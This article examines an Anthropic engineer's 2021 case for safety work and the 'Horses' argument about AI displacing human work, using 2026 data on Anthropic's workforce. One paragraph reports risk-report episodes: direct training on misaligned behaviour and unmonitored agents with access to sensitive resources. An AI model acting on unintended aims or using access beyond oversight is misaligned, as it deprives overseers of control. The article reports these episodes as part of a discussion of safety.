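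The RLHF results support both sides. They suggest that some safety lessons can only be learned with access to very large models, which is a reason to work where those models are. But if safety training also makes a model more useful, it makes the product easier to sell, which brings in money for the next, larger model.

The AI safety community broadly welcomed Anthropic in 2021, and prominent members recommended that engineers apply, but by 2026 the argument was about the company itself. Critics say it has moved from internal research and cautious demonstrations towards selling models to Amazon and the military. Many writers on LessWrong still support its safety work, while others worry that it releases models too early. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser safety commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives companies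 a reason to loosen them further.

Anthropic argues that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier. On this view, a company that stopped alone would fall behind and hardly reduce the overall risk. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which the blogger thezvi reviewed in *Anthropic Risk Report*, has a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating at the frontier. There is some evidence that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that it came first of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety index, with a C+, while three others failed. But even the most careful company can speed up the race to build powerful AI.

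The same risk report considers three ways Anthropic's models could contribute to a catastrophe: by acting on aims nobody intended, by automating research and development, and by helping someone make chemical or biological weapons. The review by thezvi also covers awkward episodes at Anthropic, such as direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run and a case where unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

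The answer may therefore depend on the job. Engineers who improve the safeguards can make such episodes rarer. For those who train the large models, as Jones apparently does now, the case for the job rests more on Anthropic's claim that others would build these models anyway.

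## What does Jones say AI is doing to human work?

Jones was thinking about this question before Claude took over any of Jones's own tasks. A homepage from April 2024 or earlier lists Jones's interests as the future of work, the concentration of power, and what might happen when many people start leaving their decisions to AI assistants. In summer 2025 Jones gave a five-minute talk on the future of work at the end of a small workshop, and published it on 8 December as *Horses*, noting that the opinions were Jones's own and not Anthropic's.

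### Steady progress, sudden displacement

Jones argues that a machine can improve steadily for decades with little effect on whoever does the same work, and then displace them soon after it catches up. Steam engines, invented in 1700, got about 20% better every decade for 200 years. The United States still had 25 million horses in 1920, but Jones says 90% of its horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Chess programs improved by about 50 Elo points a year from 1985. According to Jones, a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000, and to lose 90% ten years later.

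The chess figures are slightly inconsistent. By the Elo formula, a player who wins 90% of games is about 382 points ahead of their opponent. Going from 90% wins to 90% losses therefore takes a change of about 760 points, or 15 years at 50 points a year.

| Time | Grandmaster's lead in Elo points | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years before | 882 | 99% |
| Start | 382 | 90% |
| 5 years later | 132 | 68% |
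| 10 years later | −118 | 34% |
| 15 years later | −368 | 11% |
| 25 years later | −868 | 1% |

After ten years the grandmaster would still be winning a third of the games. But Jones's main point still holds. The computer gains the same 50 points every year, yet most of the change in results falls within about 15 years. Paid work can shift to machines faster, because employers don't have to divide it in proportion to skill. Once a machine is slightly better or cheaper, they may give it all the work.

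The history of horses is more complicated. In a Hacker News thread copied on the site frontpage, one reader objected that the internal combustion engine replaced horses, not the steam engine. Another replied that inventors had built combustion engines by about 1800 and needed most of a century to make them useful, so the history is much the same. A third pointed out that Jones's chart counts only farm horses. City horses fell from 3.5 million in 1910 to a few hundred thousand in 1930, before most of the decline on farms. So engines overtook horses at least twice, first in city transport and later in farm work. If AI follows the same pattern, it will displace people from one kind of work at a time.

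The steady trend Jones cites for AI is spending. In 2025 the world was spending the equivalent of 2% of US GDP a year on AI datacentres, and Jones expected the steady doubling of recent years to continue for a few more years. Engine efficiency and chess ratings measure what a machine can do, but spending measures what people put in, and it could double while models barely improve. The doubling also has to stop at some point, since six more doublings would bring annual spending to 128% of US GDP.

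Jones's Hex study suggests a reason to use spending as a measure of progress anyway, because each doubling of compute produced a similar gain in skill. Language models have also kept improving as spending has risen. But a chart of spending doesn't show when a model will match a particular worker, and Jones's argument depends on that timing.

### Six months

Jones's evidence comes from personal experience. In 2024 a large part of Jones's job was answering technical questions from new hires at Anthropic. Jones and other early staff answered about 4,000 a month. In December 2024 Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, Jones was getting 80% fewer questions, and Claude was answering about 30,000 a month. Jones estimated that it did so at a thousandth of the cost. Conffab's *Horses* (2025) describes the chart from the talk, in which Claude's answers start to climb in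 October 2024 and pass the human total by early 2025.

Jones added that answering questions was "only part of my job". In this example, Claude took over one task in six months, and Jones went on working at Anthropic. The figures also don't measure quality. One sceptic on Hacker News thought the chart looked like heavy use of a new feature on an internal wiki. That criticism is fair for the 30,000 figure, since people ask more questions when asking is easy. The 80% figure is harder to dismiss, because new hires who got poor answers from Claude could have gone back to Jones.

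Readers also complained about Jones's comparison of costs per word, since language models tend to write long answers to simple questions and the count includes the model's reasoning as well as its answer. This weakens the comparison, but if the thousandfold gap is per word and Claude uses 50 times as many words as Jones would, Claude is still 20 times cheaper.

Others at Anthropic noticed the same change. When the company studied its engineers and researchers in 2025, some reported that working more with AI meant working less with colleagues, and some wondered whether they would eventually automate themselves out of a job. Deseret News (2025) quotes a senior engineer from the study who was getting fewer questions from junior colleagues but acknowledged that AI could answer them faster and more effectively.

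### Coal or horses?

Jones ends the talk by saying he hopes people will get the two decades horses had, but expects "a lot less". Cheaper work doesn't always hurt the people who do it, though. In March 2026 Annie Lowrey of *The Atlantic* suggested that workers ask themselves whether they are coal or a horse. Steam engines that needed less coal for the same work made steam power cheaper, and people used so much more of it that demand for coal rose, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. If AI lets each engineer do five times as much, a company will need more engineers only if it wants more than five times as much software.

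When answers became easier to get, the number of questions in Jones's figures rose about eightfold, much as coal use did. But higher demand for a kind of work helps people only if the work still needs them, and Claude met the extra demand. If Jones's colleagues lost 80% of their questions, as Jones did, early staff went from giving 4,000 answers a month to about 800.

The economist DeLong, in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, expects software engineers to be more like coal in the short to medium term, because AI widens the range of things they can build. Over longer periods, DeLong thinks any set of tasks can end up like horses. Demand can't keep growing faster than prices fall, because people would eventually spend their whole income on one thing.

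A simple model shows what has to happen for wages to hold up. Suppose an economy can produce goods in two ways, with people using machines or with machines alone, and investors put their money wherever it earns more. Let *h* be the yearly growth in the productivity of people using machines, and *r* the yearly growth in the productivity of machines alone. If workers receive the traditional two-thirds of what they and their machines produce, then

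wage growth = 1.5 × h − 0.5 × r.

The second term is negative because investors move money out of tools for workers and into full automation as automation improves. Wages hold steady if *h* is a third of *r*. If automation improves by 10% a year, people's productivity has to grow by about 3.3% a year to keep wages steady. If it grows by only 2%, wages fall by 2% a year. People could do little to make a horse more productive, so *h* was probably close to zero for horses, and eventually most of them cost more to keep than their work was worth.

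The model assumes that machines alone can make anything people make. In *You are not a horse*, the economist Albrecht accepts that if AI were a perfect substitute for human labour, any cost advantage would lead to all the work going to AI. But Albrecht thinks the whole argument depends on that assumption. To be a perfect substitute, AI would have to replace people at the same rate in every task. If it can do the work of 1,000 engineers but only two piano teachers, there is still a good case for human piano teachers. The worry is also old; the economist Wassily Leontief raised it in the early 1980s. Unlike horses, people can retrain, own shares in the machines, and vote for governments that will share out the gains.

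A good reply in Jones's defense is that changing jobs protects people from a machine that does one thing, but a general AI may learn the next job faster than they can. Companies can also run as many copies of it as they have chips for, so using AI for engineering need not stop them from using it to teach piano too. Engines replaced most working horses without being able to do everything a horse can do. The reply is weakest on voting, because what people do with the gains from AI is a political choice, which Jones's chart of horses doesn't cover.

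Anthropic may have some influence over *h*. Its chief economist, Peter McCrory, told a Harvard audience in September 2026 that the company was exploring whether it could steer AI towards making workers more productive instead of replacing them. McCrory did not know whether this was possible, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026).

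### The same company a year later

Jones doesn't seem to have published a follow-up in 2026, but Anthropic has released a lot of data on its own workforce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 employees' AI agents ran for six hours for every hour employees worked. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to 1. Agents' hours had first exceeded employees' hours only that spring. The ratio probably overstates how much work the agents did, because it excludes only waits of more than 30 minutes, so shorter pauses may count as work.

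Engineers were also committing about five times as much code each as in December 2025, though Wilmers and colleagues warn that more code isn't necessarily better code or better business. Engineers who adopted agents produced much more than those who did not, but keen engineers may have adopted agents first, which would exaggerate the difference. Their colleagues deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than human code. Anthropic said in an October securities filing that Claude made over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

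Anthropic's figures for research show the sort of jump that Jones described. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. International Business Times' *AI Is Doing More Of The Work Behind New AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the figures in September, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI.

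Yet Anthropic's staff roughly tripled in a year, whereas horses were replaced by engines. One reason is that AI agents need people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. The share of sessions that employees spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%, and the typical employee's time in meetings rose by 20%.

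People can't keep up with the output either. At 250 words a minute, an engineer or researcher would need 424 hours to read what their agents write in a week, and a week has only 168. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, connects this to an old finding in safety science that automation changes people's work rather than reducing it. Agents also interrupt people, and one Anthropic engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger.

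The clearest losses are among people Anthropic has not hired. Junior employees fell from 27% to 9% of its technical hires and from 21% to 14% of its technical staff. The number of junior hires would still have held steady if technical hiring had tripled. But job adverts for juniors also fell sharply, and about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software managers reported hiring less because of AI.

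Anthropic sells the product that it credits with these changes, and it could gain from making Claude look like a replacement for staff. The study came out shortly before an expected stock market listing, and outside researchers questioned in the *Guardian* how it was framed and the motives behind it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). Some support comes from outside Anthropic, but only from other users of Claude. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies described few layoffs but reduced hiring. The number of horses in cities fell in a similar way, as farms stopped breeding replacements.

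Anthropic's staff get Claude early and know it well, so a change that took six months there could take years at other employers, such as a hospital or a bank. Other companies were also slower to act on GPT-3 than Jones expected in 2020.

### Would the 2021 appeal still work?

Agents now do much of the well-defined coding that Jones used as a test for applicants in "AI Safety Needs Great Engineers". Anthropic's hiring managers now care more about judgement and the ability to work alone, and less about technical expertise. Co-founder Jack Clark similarly says in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* that the company hires more people with long experience because good intuition is worth more when Claude can run the experiments.

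Jones's view that engineers didn't need a background in machine learning has therefore held up well. But the suggestion that they could learn enough in a few months of full-time study no longer holds, at least as a way into Anthropic, because it prepares them for the junior jobs that are becoming scarce. The company's bottleneck in 2021 was a lack of people to build the software for experiments, and now it is a lack of people with time to check what the agents produce. Safety research still needs great engineers, because somebody has to decide which parts of those 424 hours to read and build tools to monitor the rest.

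Hochstein points out that companies that stop hiring juniors will eventually run out of seniors. New hires learned from experienced staff partly by asking the questions that Jones used to answer, and Claude may answer them faster without teaching the same judgement. Anthropic gives employees shares, tracks which jobs are at risk and moves people into new roles, but Wilmers and colleagues concede that none of this directly addresses the slowdown in junior hiring.
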